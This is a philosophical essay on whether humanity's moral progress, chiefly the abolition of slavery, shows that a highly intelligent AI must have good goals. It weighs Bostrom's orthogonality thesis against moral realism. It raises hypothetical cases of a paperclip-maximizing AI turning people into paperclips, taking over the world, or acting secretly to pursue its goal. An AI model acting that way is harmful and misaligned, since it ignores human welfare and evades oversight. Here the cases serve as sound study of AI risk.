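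A person who notices an inconsistency between two moral judgments can resolve it by changing either one. When American abolitionists objected that slaves were chained, denied independence and the vote, and beaten, defenders of slavery replied that the army also used chains, that women had neither independence nor the vote, and that children were beaten too. These replies were consistent enough, but a modern reader would use the same comparisons to criticize how soldiers, women and children were treated. Anderson (2015) concludes from this history that philosophical arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, largely failed against biases that racism and inequality had entrenched.

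Arguments can still influence people slowly. Men who wanted to keep women out of politics often said they were protecting them. Sauer thinks even such an excuse can do some good, because once it becomes clear that excluding women leaves them more open to abuse, the people who made the excuse are under pressure to actually protect them.

Intelligence therefore plays a real role in moral progress, but reasoning can only extend concern that already exists. The mother in the village already loved Marius. A paperclip maximizer could follow the whole argument and agree that nothing important separates the two young men, since it cares about neither.

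### Knowledge, security and institutions

People also became less cruel because they gave up false beliefs. Buchanan and Powell describe how discrimination produces evidence that seems to justify it. If a society keeps women out of school and gives them only menial work, few of them can show what they are capable of, and everyday experience seems to confirm that they aren't capable of much. Once some women get an education, it becomes harder to believe that women are incapable. A man who already thought that capable people should have a say in government may then support votes for women without wanting anything new.

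In some cases, people only have to learn what their neighbours think. Sauer's examples are foot-binding and female genital cutting. Parents may hate to hurt their daughters but do it because they believe that everyone else does it and expects the same of them. If they learn that most other parents hate it too, the practice can collapse very fast, without any change in their wish to spare their daughters.

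Knowledge doesn't always have this effect, even when it comes from experience. Brown tells of some princes from what is now Nigeria who traded in slaves and were then enslaved themselves. They were shipped to the Americas, reached England, and eventually returned home, where they immediately resumed slave trading. Apparently they still thought slavery was acceptable for other people.

Another explanation is that people become kinder when they feel safe. Sauer thinks Buchanan and Powell explain convincingly how moral concern shrinks. In their account, economic turmoil or political instability makes people hostile to outsiders, and so can a demagogue who persuades them that they are in danger. He thinks they have much less to say about what makes concern grow. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart tried to explain that growth, arguing that economic development brings education, less deference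 to authority and more demand for personal freedom. Household technology may also have helped, since women's entry into politics and paid work closely followed the spread of washing machines and other large appliances.

But wealthy societies have often been cruel. Brown rejects the theory as an explanation of abolition because the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, as Rome had been. Even where security does make people more generous, it does so through human emotions. Intelligence contributes indirectly, by helping to make a society rich. A machine would not become more generous when it was safe unless it had something like those emotions, whether from its makers or from some other source.

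Sauer attributes moral progress mainly to institutions. In the Middle Ages, the German city of Magdeburg developed laws under which a man was no longer held responsible for a murder his son had committed. Over several centuries, more than 80 other cities copied Magdeburg's charter and laws. Punishing only the murderer is fairer, and it also deters murder better, since murderers can't pass the punishment on to their relatives. Cities with such laws became better places to live, which gave other cities a reason to copy them, so the laws could spread without citizens becoming more compassionate.

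Sauer believes that cultural change in general has a mild bias towards improvement. People pass on rules they find appealing or easy to accept, so a rule against blowing one's nose into the tablecloth will outlast one requiring a top hat at dinner. Rules that appeal to sympathy or a sense of fairness have a similar advantage. Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis, whom he quotes, point out that punishment alone can sustain any rule, kind or cruel. If they are right that feelings make some rules more likely to last than others, then much of the direction of moral progress comes from sympathies that humans already had. The same process might take a society of minds with other feelings in an entirely different direction.

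### Movements and honour

Anderson gives more credit to "contention", which for her ranges from petitions and lawsuits to strikes, boycotts and, at the extreme, war. White abolitionists often tried to make their audiences pity the slaves, but pity fades quickly. As Sauer reports her argument, Black people were more effective when they demanded respect and resisted oppression, because this showed that they were entitled to respect. She counts this as a way of learning, since it corrected a bias that people had not corrected through argument.

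Emancipation also tested the common assumption that nobody would do hard work unless forced. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried free labour after slavery, and how freed people shaped the idea of freedom by disputing the terms of their work. Accounts of the results differ. Sauer says comparisons between free workers in Jamaica and slaves in Cuba gave abolitionists powerful new evidence. Brown says the slaveholders who predicted that little would get done without slavery "turned out to be largely right". If Brown is right, Britain stood by emancipation despite disappointing results, which suggests that its commitment didn't depend on them.

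In Anderson's account, the powerful learned because other people could make them uncomfortable. Greater intelligence might help someone understand a moral complaint sooner, but it might equally help them put down a strike. An agent that nobody could resist would not have to learn this way.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah adds honour to the list. In *The Honor Code* (2010), he notes that the arguments against duelling, foot-binding and slavery were familiar long before people gave these practices up. He thinks the change came when the practices began to bring shame instead of respect. A gentleman who stops duelling because people have started to laugh at duellists still has the same goal of being well thought of. Honour can therefore improve conduct greatly without changing final goals, at least until a generation grows up that finds duelling repugnant in itself. It also has no effect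 on an agent that doesn't care what others think of it, except when their opinion affects its plans.

### Test scores and attitudes

These explanations are about whole societies, but psychologists have also looked for the link in individuals by comparing children's intelligence test scores with their attitudes as adults. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) used a representative sample of 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Those who scored higher at the age of ten tended to be more liberal and less traditional at thirty. They were generally more opposed to racism, more in favour of women working and more trusting of democracy. The association was strong, and very similar for men and women. Educational qualifications partly mediated it, but the social class of people's jobs did not.

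*Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* also found, in two British samples totalling 15,874 people, that lower intelligence scores in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood, largely because people with lower scores were more likely to hold conservative views. In the United States, Carl (2014) found that people whose verbal intelligence was one standard deviation above average were between 0.10 and 0.32 standard deviations more liberal. If we treat the higher figure as a simple correlation, verbal intelligence accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how liberal people are, so many very intelligent people could still be bigoted.

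However, Carl counts support for free markets as "liberal". Lewis and Bates, in *Higher levels of childhood intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism*, found the same tendency in two British groups of more than 7,100 people each. Anyone who takes the results on racism as a sign that intelligence improves people's values also has to account for the results on economics. In a study of 7,279 students at a selective American university, Kemmelmeier (2008) found that some kinds of conservatism went with lower verbal ability and others with higher. Students at both political extremes scored above those in the centre.

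It is hard to separate the causes, because clever children may have better-educated parents, and they stay longer at school, where they meet different people and ideas. *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment* (Batty et al., 2010) therefore looked at family background, education and occupation alongside test scores at eleven, in a sample of 8,804 people born in 1958. A more basic problem is that all these people grew up in much the same society, which statistical controls can't correct for. Perhaps bright children are just quicker to pick up the views of the educated people around them, which in Britain in 2000 included disapproval of racism but in ancient Athens might have included Aristotle's view that some people are slaves by nature.

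Questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to final goals. Someone may reject racism because they want everyone to flourish, because they have read that racial stereotypes are false, or because they would be embarrassed to say anything else. So the studies suggest that intelligence and moral attitudes are related in modern Britain and America, but they don't show that greater intelligence gave anyone a new final goal.

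### How Britain came to abolish slavery

Abolition is the example of moral progress that philosophers cite most often, and historians know a great deal about how it happened. The argument against slavery was much older than the movement to abolish it. Late Roman and early medieval lawyers already regarded slavery as contrary to nature, and in the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. The slaves themselves needed no persuading. But as Brown told 80,000 Hours, European thinkers held ideas about natural rights for hundreds of years without starting a movement against slavery. He doesn't find this mysterious, since he himself walks past homeless people lying on warm grates on winter mornings in New York, thinks that it shouldn't be this way, and goes to work.

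The Quakers were the first community to turn consistently against slavery. In the 1680s and 1690s, some of them began to argue that slavery required violence, which Quakers reject, and produced riches and pride, which Quakers are supposed to avoid. By the 1760s and 1770s, they were telling members to give up their slaves or leave. They did this partly because they feared they had become less devout than their grandparents and wanted to recover a sense of who they were. It also helped that they had no clergy with the power to silence dissenters.

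Where Quakers lived mattered at least as much. In Pennsylvania and the other northern colonies, slaves were usually 5 or 10 per cent of the population, and Quakers could question slavery without threatening everyone's livelihood. In Barbados, where the whole economy depended on slaves and sugar, the majority soon silenced the dissenters, and the island's Quakers never became important abolitionists. They had the same religion as the northern Quakers and could have used the same arguments, and there is no reason to think they were less intelligent.

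Britain and its American colonies then began to quarrel. The colonists said that Parliament was violating their natural rights, and a Quaker publicist named Anthony Benezet asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers took up the theme and called the colonists hypocrites. The colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves in the first place. According to Brown, neither side intended to free any slaves. But after years of these accusations, slavery had become something that people could be blamed for, and opposing it had become a sign of virtue. Brown's account therefore gives some support to Appiah's view about honour, though in this case the two sides first appealed to honour to discredit each other.

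A movement still had to come out of it, and Brown gives particular credit to Thomas Clarkson, who was the first person to think of a national campaign against the slave trade and made it his life's work. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, which was easy in a country with hardly any slaves. Moving Parliament was far harder, because the slaveholders had powerful friends there. The campaigners won in 1807, after the prime minister, William Pitt, died and a new government, which lasted about a year, brought in several politicians who had long opposed the trade. They won again in 1833 because an electoral reform, passed for other reasons, had changed who sat in Parliament. Even then, Parliament compensated the slaveholders for the loss of their slaves.

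Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) offered a more cynical explanation, that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer useful to British capitalism. Few historians now accept this in its simple form. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) did much to undermine it, and later calculations suggest that slavery in the British Caribbean could have kept growing. Brown knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

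If neither old ideas nor falling profits brought about abolition, it may not have been inevitable. William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue, in *What We Owe the Future*, that slavery might have lasted much longer without the abolitionists. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) says that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. Brown thinks the movement was very unlikely to appear, but that once it existed, some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely. He accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise, and that historians have more to learn about why abolition and the Industrial Revolution came at about the same time.

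Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill's story about moral pioneers leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. MacAskill doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. This is a fair complaint about the causes, but it doesn't make abolition look more like a product of reasoning. Slaves who burned plantations had wanted to be free all along, but their chance of winning had changed.

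The case is a problem for anyone who thinks that learning is enough for moral progress. If Brown is right, Britain could have gone on getting richer and better informed for generations while keeping its slaves. If he is wrong and abolition was bound to come, the reason might have been democracy, industry or revolt, with intelligence at most a distant cause. The worldwide agreement that followed is also weaker evidence than it seems. Britain spent much of the nineteenth century pressing other countries to give up the slave trade, so we can't assume that each of them reached the same conclusion independently.

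### What changed and what stayed the same

Between Aristotle's time and Clarkson's, people learned an enormous amount and remade most of their institutions, but as far as anyone can tell, their brains stayed much the same. Sauer points out that nearly all the changes philosophers call moral progress are very recent, after hundreds of thousands of years in which very little happened. A child born in 1600 was probably about as capable of learning to reason as one born in 1900, but the one born in 1900 would grow up among people who took it for granted that slavery was wrong.

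In Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, many volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Sauer suspects that people from the Middle Ages would behave about as well as we do in the same experiment. He also thinks a modern liberal who travelled back to a more bigoted age would soon pick up its attitudes. These are guesses, but they fit his view that moral progress is stored in institutions and that each generation has to learn it again.

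Societies arguably became more intelligent even if their members didn't, since Britain as a whole was much better at prediction and planning in 1833 than in 1633. But most of the causes of abolition worked through pressure between people who wanted different things. A single agent that becomes better at planning may have nothing like that pressure inside it.

The studies of test scores compare minds of different ability, but only within the ordinary range of British and American people, nearly all of whom start life with some capacity for sympathy. The rise in scores during the twentieth century is the closest thing to a change in reasoning ability across whole populations, but it coincided with mass schooling, smaller families and better health, any of which might have changed attitudes by itself.

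## Whether moral progress refutes the claim of possibility

Nobody can refute the possibility version just by pointing out that people have become kinder. Still, one can construct an argument that starts from moral progress and concludes that no highly intelligent agent could want nothing but paperclips. It needs five premises:

1. There has been moral progress.
2. The best explanation of this progress is that people have learned more moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
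3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn these truths.
4. Any agent that learns them is moved to act on them.
5. This motive is strong enough to displace any final goal that conflicts with it.

If all five are true, a paperclip maximizer that became intelligent enough would discover that it ought not to turn people into paperclips, and it would want to stop more than it wanted paperclips. A highly intelligent paperclip maximizer would then be impossible, and so would a highly intelligent agent with any other immoral final goal. That class of agents is large enough that its impossibility would refute Bostrom's thesis.

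This argument depends less on moral progress than it seems to. If there are moral truths, the conclusion follows from the last three premises even if human beings have never improved morally. Progress can only add some evidence that moral truths exist and that at least one kind of mind can find them, because the rest of the argument is about every possible mind and history covers only one species.

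### Huemer's case for moral truths

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that people have been learning moral truths. He is answering "debunkers", who trace moral beliefs to emotions, culture or genes and conclude that such beliefs would be a poor guide to moral truths even if there were any. Huemer replies that debunkers can't explain the direction in which moral beliefs have changed. He says that people all over the world have been moving for centuries towards liberalism, by which he means treating persons as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Nearly every ethicist alive is a liberal in this sense.

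Huemer's evidence goes beyond slavery and votes for women. Medieval courts could put people to death for stealing cabbages or picking up sticks on the Sabbath. In 1804, the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half are now. Gandhi led a non-violent movement against the British Empire, but he would most likely have been killed at once if he had tried the same against Genghis Khan. Huemer infers that the British had much more of a conscience than earlier conquerors.

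He doesn't think this could be random drift, because the changes on different issues all fit one outlook, have moved in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society.

Genetic change seems a poor explanation for the spread of liberal values. If these values help people to reproduce, it is odd that they failed to spread during the first two hundred thousand years of human existence. If they don't help, natural selection may explain why our ancestors were illiberal but not why we are less so. (A realist can agree that the old values were an evolved bias.) The change was also far too fast to be explained by liberal values only recently beginning to help. American segregation laws ended in the 1960s, and there is no reason to think that racists suddenly started having fewer children. Huemer also objects to the suggestion that a gene makes people liberal once they are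 rich and secure, since aristocrats were both and still oppressed others.

Culture can change faster than genes, but Huemer asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Lincoln freed slaves partly to help the Union win a war. That explains abolition in America, but every other country has abolished slavery too. If slavery, torture, war and dictatorship each lost support for separate local reasons, it would be an enormous coincidence that the changes all went the same way.

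His own explanation is that morality has developed much as science has. Some ancient Egyptians believed that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and today astronomers in Egypt and Japan agree about how it formed. People started out badly wrong about morality too. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and see slightly further, though rarely very far. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but would not tolerate atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents, and they have more influence because many of them are writers, professors or politicians. Once reformers win, the next generation can start where they stopped.

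Huemer thinks that the injustice of slavery explains its abolition by making it predictable, though he does not claim that moral facts cause events. On his account, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people were likely to come to see it that way. People tend to abolish practices they consider seriously unjust, so they were likely to abolish slavery.

Huemer's argument depends on the generalization about what human beings abolish, because recognizing an injustice leads people to end it only if they mind injustice. He needs the generalization to be true only of humans, whereas the argument against the possibility version works only if something like it is true of every sufficiently intelligent agent.

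### Explaining progress without moral truths

Huemer is answering debunkers such as Sharon Street, who argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. She asks how that influence relates to the truths realists believe in. If there is no relation, our values could be right only by a remarkable coincidence, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, presumably our ancestors had more descendants because they could detect moral truths. But it is simpler to suppose that people who cared for their children had more descendants whether or not caring for them was right.

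Some realists reply that survival really is good, so evolution gave people some true beliefs by favouring those that helped them survive. Huemer replies, correctly, that evolution can't explain recent changes. But Street claims only that selection shaped basic tendencies, and she leaves room for culture and reflection to shape opinions on matters such as segregation. The dispute therefore depends on whether culture and reflection could have produced the trend without anyone detecting a moral truth.

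Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the moral changes that impress Huemer are much less of a coincidence if they influenced one another. Slavery was often racist, so opposing either slavery or racism helped to discredit the other, and movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's language of rights. Countries copied, bargained with and sometimes forced one another. They negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 at the United Nations, just after a war that had frightened everyone involved. Many countries also industrialized and joined the same global economy, so they faced similar problems and often found similar solutions.

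Huemer also objects that logic alone never obliges anyone to care about outsiders. Hopster answers with the example of a man who loves his dog, hates dog fighting and eats meat. A vegetarian friend asks him what makes factory farming any better than dog fighting. He can change his mind about one of them or look for a relevant difference, but he probably won't be content to contradict himself. This pressure to be consistent could drive much moral change. Hopster admits that it could also lead people to care about fewer beings, and explains why concern has widened partly by historical experience, such as that of Nazi rule. That experience taught people to value equality only because they were already horrified by what the Nazis had done, but ordinary sympathy is enough to explain their horror.

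The realist's explanation also predicts very little. Arguments against slavery were centuries old before a movement formed around them. If people were responding to a moral truth, why did they take so long? Huemer can say that bias held them back and that reformers move in small steps, but he could have said the same if abolition had come in 1500 or 2000. (Hopster's own answer, that abolition had to wait until wage labour offered an alternative, is more specific but may give economics too much credit, since slavery in the British Caribbean was still profitable.)

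Other critics question whether there has been convergence at all. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, says that "What we've seen is change, not convergence", and that rising wealth explains differences in values better than the gradual discovery of moral truth does. The World Values Survey gives this some support, since countries moved further apart on most questions. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* adds that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to evidence, so realists have to show that they agreed for the right reasons. Britain's long campaign to make other countries give up the slave trade is an obvious problem for realists here.

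In *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* (2023), Olof Leffler argues that moral progress counts against Huemer's realism. Leffler accepts that there has been moral progress and is willing to grant that people have converged on roughly the values Huemer describes. But progress also indicates how much moral beliefs depend on upbringing, fashion and group loyalty. If these influences have nothing to do with the moral facts, they have probably led us astray. If they lead us towards the facts, realists need to explain how, and Huemer's explanation is poor by scientific standards because it relies on facts that cause nothing and on experts who intuit them. It can't predict when an expert will intuit a truth, or distinguish that from intuiting a falsehood. By contrast, one can test the hypothesis that trade makes countries more peaceful by making them think better of each other.

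Leffler argues against non-naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are causally inert and that we know them by rational intuition. The argument does not apply to "Cornell realists", who think that moral facts are causes like any others and that the badness of slavery may therefore have helped bring about its abolition. So even if Leffler is right, moral progress might still reflect growing knowledge of moral facts that have causal effects.

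Sauer, who believes in moral progress but not in mind-independent moral facts, examines what he calls the Simple Argument: there is moral progress, moral progress requires moral facts, so there are moral facts. "Requires" could mean that the facts helped cause the progress, or only that calling a change an improvement makes no sense without them. Sauer rejects the argument even on the weaker reading. He says that realists and their critics both assume that societies began by disagreeing and slowly came to agree. He thinks that people everywhere have always shared their most basic values, so there is no convergence to explain. If Sauer is right, Huemer loses his main evidence, though Huemer could still ask why people who shared those values took so long to apply them to slaves.

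Huemer's explanation is therefore a serious contender, but the natural explanations are more detailed and assume less. Even if he is right and the abolitionists did discover a truth that holds for everyone, the three remaining premises would still need support.

### Would any intelligent agent learn moral truths?

Some moral realists who doubt the orthogonality thesis think moral progress does refute the claim of possibility. They use an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, about a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, the operation hurts as much as it would on any other day, and he minds the pain. Parfit thinks the man's preference is irrational even though he has no false beliefs about pain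 or the calendar.

These realists argue that if we can know by reason that Tuesdays are nothing special, a machine far cleverer than any human could know by reason that suffering is bad and paperclips are not worth pursuing. A machine capable of taking over the world would know calculus, and it would know without observation that there can't be a married bachelor. They see no reason why it would work out every kind of abstract truth except moral truth. Evolution built humans to survive and breed, yet they have used their general ability to reason to criticize some of the instincts it gave them.

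The comparison with mathematics is the best part of this case. A machine that didn't know calculus would build bad rockets, but it is much harder to say what a machine would get wrong if it had no moral beliefs of its own. To predict people, it would have to know what they think is wrong and how they behave when someone does it, but not whether they are right. If moral facts cause nothing, as Huemer believes, ignorance of them will not make a rocket crash. He believes that mathematical facts cause nothing either, but engineers need them to make predictions. The machine doesn't have to contradict itself either, because a morality centered on paperclips can be consistent.

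Cornell realists can more easily explain why an intelligent machine would learn moral facts. If, as they hold, moral facts are among the causes of what happens in the world, a machine that predicts well has a reason to learn them. But this makes it easier to doubt that moral knowledge motivates. A machine could know exactly which policies make people miserable and provoke revolts, and use this to predict the labour supply without being moved to prevent the misery.

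Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man in Parfit's example is irrational. He points out that either way, the man could be superb at planning, including at scheduling operations for Tuesdays. He makes a similar point about morality. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, an agent could lack the faculty this requires and still be flawless at finding means to its ends.

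Bostrom excludes moral insight from what he calls intelligence, but that doesn't make his thesis true by definition. It would be false if moral blindness always ruined an agent's ability to predict and plan. His definition also suits his purpose, which is to work out what powerful systems would do. Knowing that a paperclip maximizer was not fully rational would do little to protect people from it.

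Bostrom has two further replies to anyone who thinks that beliefs can motivate without a desire. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs move it to do. Or it might work so differently from humans that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires, in which case a theory of how moral beliefs motivate humans would not apply to it.

### Would moral knowledge move it?

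Some critics expect a superintelligence to master ethics because they think moral reasoning develops together with other kinds of reasoning. The philosopher Peter Railton, for instance, cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that the two are linked. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and that being good at moral reasoning is an ability. A superintelligence could write better ethics papers than anyone alive without caring about what it ought to do.

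Moral internalism seems to close this gap, since on that view a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it. Olle Häggström has set out a version of the motivating belief objection, which combines internalism with realism, and Dung notes that its assumptions are fairly popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were divided on motivation, with 41.18 per cent for internalism and 44.80 per cent for externalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks that realists are especially likely to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

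Many internalists also hold only a conditional version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. But Dung assumes the strongest version for the sake of argument, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, and argues that even this would not make a superintelligence moral.

Internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, who understand morality well in theory but are completely unmoved by it. An amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and never feels any inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor isn't making a genuine moral judgement when calling lying wrong. Perhaps the professor means only that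 other people call it "wrong", or lacks real competence with the concept.

If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. That conclusion is about how to describe the machine and wouldn't save anyone, so it is, as Dung remarks, "not comforting."

This reply is convincing, and it creates a dilemma for the argument from progress. If knowing that killing is wrong requires being moved by that knowledge, then moral knowledge always motivates, but we no longer have a reason to expect every intelligent agent to acquire it. If the machine does know that killing is wrong, because it understands all the arguments and applies the word "wrong" correctly, then intelligence may be enough for moral knowledge, but moral knowledge isn't enough for motivation.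 The argument works only if there is a single kind of knowledge that every intelligent agent would acquire and that would move every agent that acquired it.

A realist could claim that anyone who truly understands what agony is like will be moved to prevent it. This is a causal claim, so definitions can't settle it. It may be true of most people, but people mind their own agony before they do any philosophy, and most already have some sympathy for others. Their reactions are therefore weak evidence about how a mind that has only ever cared about paperclips would react.

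The new motive would also have to be strong enough to displace the agent's final goal. Moral objections haven't stopped the historian Christopher Leslie Brown from eating meat, and hardly any internalists claim that moral judgements are that strong.

### The pebble-sorters

In *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a species whose great passion is building correct heaps of pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that the number of pebbles has to be prime. They began with small heaps of 23 or 29. Then a great leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the centuries, the smartest and best educated came to feel that 91, which is 7 times 13, was incorrect, and all those heaps were scattered, even Biko's original. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until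 a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, two numbers whose product is 1,957.

The pebble-sorters are about to build artificial intelligence, and most of them aren't worried, because smarter creatures have always made better heaps. Fish make no heaps at all, and the pebble-sorters' nearest evolutionary cousins make only heaps of 2 or 3, and occasionally a heap of 9, which the pebble-sorters consider stupid. They therefore expect a vastly more intelligent mind to see at a glance that a heap of 8 is ridiculous.

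It would know that 8 isn't prime, but it would have no reason to build prime heaps, or any other heaps, unless it happened to want some.

The parable closely fits the argument from progress. The pebble-sorters have made real progress by their own standard by learning truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, since 91 was never prime, whatever Biko thought. Any intelligent agent could learn the same truths. The trend also has the features that impress Huemer, because it follows a single principle, has lasted for millennia and has crossed borders. Opinions about heaps have improved, although a few cynics say they have merely drifted. The pebble-sorters' only mistake is to assume that whoever knows which heaps are correct will want to build them.

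Realists will answer that morality, unlike pebble-sorting, gives everyone reasons to act. If torture is wrong, everyone has a reason not to torture people, whatever they care about. The fact that 91 is divisible by 7 gives a reason only to those who already care about heaps. The pebble-sorters wrongly believe that their heaps have the same kind of importance as morality, whereas realists think we are right to believe this about torture.

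The realist's reply is fair against anyone who thinks the parable proves that morality is a local taste. Yudkowsky's silly subject makes it easy to assume that the pebble-sorters' values have no authority over anyone else. But the realist is now relying on a theory of what moral truths are like, and history doesn't support that theory, because the pebble-sorters find the same kinds of evidence in their past that we find in ours and are just as confident. Having a reason is also different from having a motive, so even if a paperclip maximizer has an excellent reason not to torture people, it may care no more about that reason than we care about prime heaps.

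A better distinction between the two cases is that pain matters to whoever feels it, while the choice of heap doesn't matter to the pebbles. An agent that can suffer therefore already cares about one of the things morality is about. This may make morality easier than pebble-sorting for many kinds of minds to share. It doesn't follow that every intelligent agent can suffer, or that an agent that cares about its own pain must care about anyone else's.

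### One amoral genius

A trend towards kindness among human beings can't refute a claim about which agents could exist. Similarly, people in many countries have grown taller over the past 150 years, but this doesn't show that short people are impossible.

A single brilliant person with terrible goals, however, does support the possibility version. Besides Kaczynski, Armstrong's list of scientists includes the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, who was a fervent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. Scott Aaronson argues that most of the professors who became Nazis were second-rate, and names the physicist Pascual Jordan as one of the few exceptions. Even if he is right about most of them, the exceptions are enough to support a claim about possibility.

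Ishii alone doesn't prove the whole possibility version. His goals were human ones, and perhaps neither he nor anyone else has been intelligent enough to see the moral truth clearly. A critic could say that intelligence guarantees good goals only above some level that no human has ever reached. But then the abolitionists didn't reach it either, so their progress can't show what happens to minds that do. At most, the critic can extend the human trend upwards and predict that more intelligent agents will usually be better, which is a forecast about likely agents. Aaronson finds it hard to believe that an AI would master all of human moral philosophy and never use it to question its orders to make paperclips, but he accepts that this is possible.

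### What a denier has to assert

Armstrong tries to bring out how much a person has to believe in order to reject the possibility version. There would have to be some goal G, neither hopelessly complex nor about the agent's own intelligence, of which all of these claims were true:

- No efficient algorithm that could exist in the real world has goal G. ("Efficient" is his preferred word for "intelligent".)
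- If a being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources tried to design such an algorithm, it would fail.
- A human society would also fail, even if it was desperate to succeed and had a million years, vast resources and deep knowledge of AI.
- A human society with great resources that was highly motivated to achieve G itself could not do so.
- The same goes for any society of aliens.
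- No pattern of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, could produce a highly efficient agent that pursued G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one either.

Armstrong finds all of these extraordinarily strong. He says the later claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so they are not seven separate objections. He thinks the claim about a human society pursuing G is especially hard to believe, given what we know of human nature, but a realist has a good reply. If someone threatened to destroy a country unless it made paperclips, its people would no doubt make many, but only to stay alive. This would show only that intelligent beings can pursue paperclips as a means, which nobody denies.

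The claims about designing an agent are harder for a realist to answer. A realist who accepts all five premises must say that every such project would fail, because any agent the designers built would see the moral truth once it was intelligent enough, and would stop pursuing G. It is hard to see how this would happen in the simplest kind of agent Armstrong considers, which keeps predicting and scoring separate, like the game-playing program that becomes very good at losing when someone reverses its scores. Such an agent would predict the disapproval of moral philosophers as it predicts anything else, without changing how it scores outcomes.

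Many AI systems don't separate predicting from scoring this neatly, but the possibility version requires only one workable design that does. To refute it, the realist would have to show that no system with this design could ever become highly intelligent. That would be a surprising discovery about how minds can work, and the history of abolition gives us no reason to expect it.

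## Whether reflection would lead capable agents away from bad goals

A clever agent might start with a terrible goal and reject it after reflection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that people can do this. Even someone whose parents taught them to care only about paperclips could give up that goal, and the abolition of slavery looks like whole societies doing something similar. It would be odd if a far more intelligent agent couldn't do the same.

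This threatens the no-added-difficulty version of orthogonality, Yudkowsky's strong form. If clear thinking tends to remove bad goals, a paperclip maximizer needs a blind spot that an agent working for money doesn't. On Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form would also be false if an agent found it especially hard to ensure that it kept wanting paperclips, or to design a successor that wanted them.

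### Four ways to revise a value

A Bristol merchant who owned shares in slave ships in the 1780s might, a few years later, have sold the shares and signed a petition against the trade. His change could have several quite different causes.

He may have corrected a factual belief. He used to think the captives were murderers whom African courts had condemned to death, until a ship's surgeon told him how traders really got them. He had always thought it wrong to sell innocent people, so his goals have not changed.

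Or he may have resolved a conflict between values he already held. He wanted a good return on his money, and he wanted to treat others as he would like them to treat him, and he had managed never to think about both at once. When a preacher made him do so, he decided that the second mattered more. His priorities have changed, but he cares about the same things. (He could also have decided that the money mattered more.)

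He may have made a vague value precise. He had always hated cruelty without asking what it covered. Flogging obviously counted, but he had never considered whether it was cruel to sell a healthy, well-fed man away from his wife. Now that he has, he thinks it is. It's hard to say whether he has discovered what he meant by cruelty all along or has given the word a wider meaning.

Lastly, he may have acquired a new final goal. Suppose the captives had mattered to him only as cargo, and none of his principles, however he interpreted them, gave him a reason to care about them. Then he spent a year working beside a freed sailor, grew fond of him, and came to want people like his friend to be free for their own sake, even if it cost him money.

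His signature on the petition would look the same in every case, but only in the last has he replaced a final goal, and friendship caused that change. It is much harder to imagine convincingly how an argument could cause it, because an argument has to start from something the listener already believes or wants. Unless some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, as internalists think, a man who wants nothing that the argument appeals to can agree with every step and still keep his shares.

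A paperclip maximizer going through the same changes would constantly correct its factual beliefs. It would have no conflicts between final values to resolve, because it has only one. If buying steel openly is cheaper but buying it secretly is safer, it would choose whichever leads to more paperclips.

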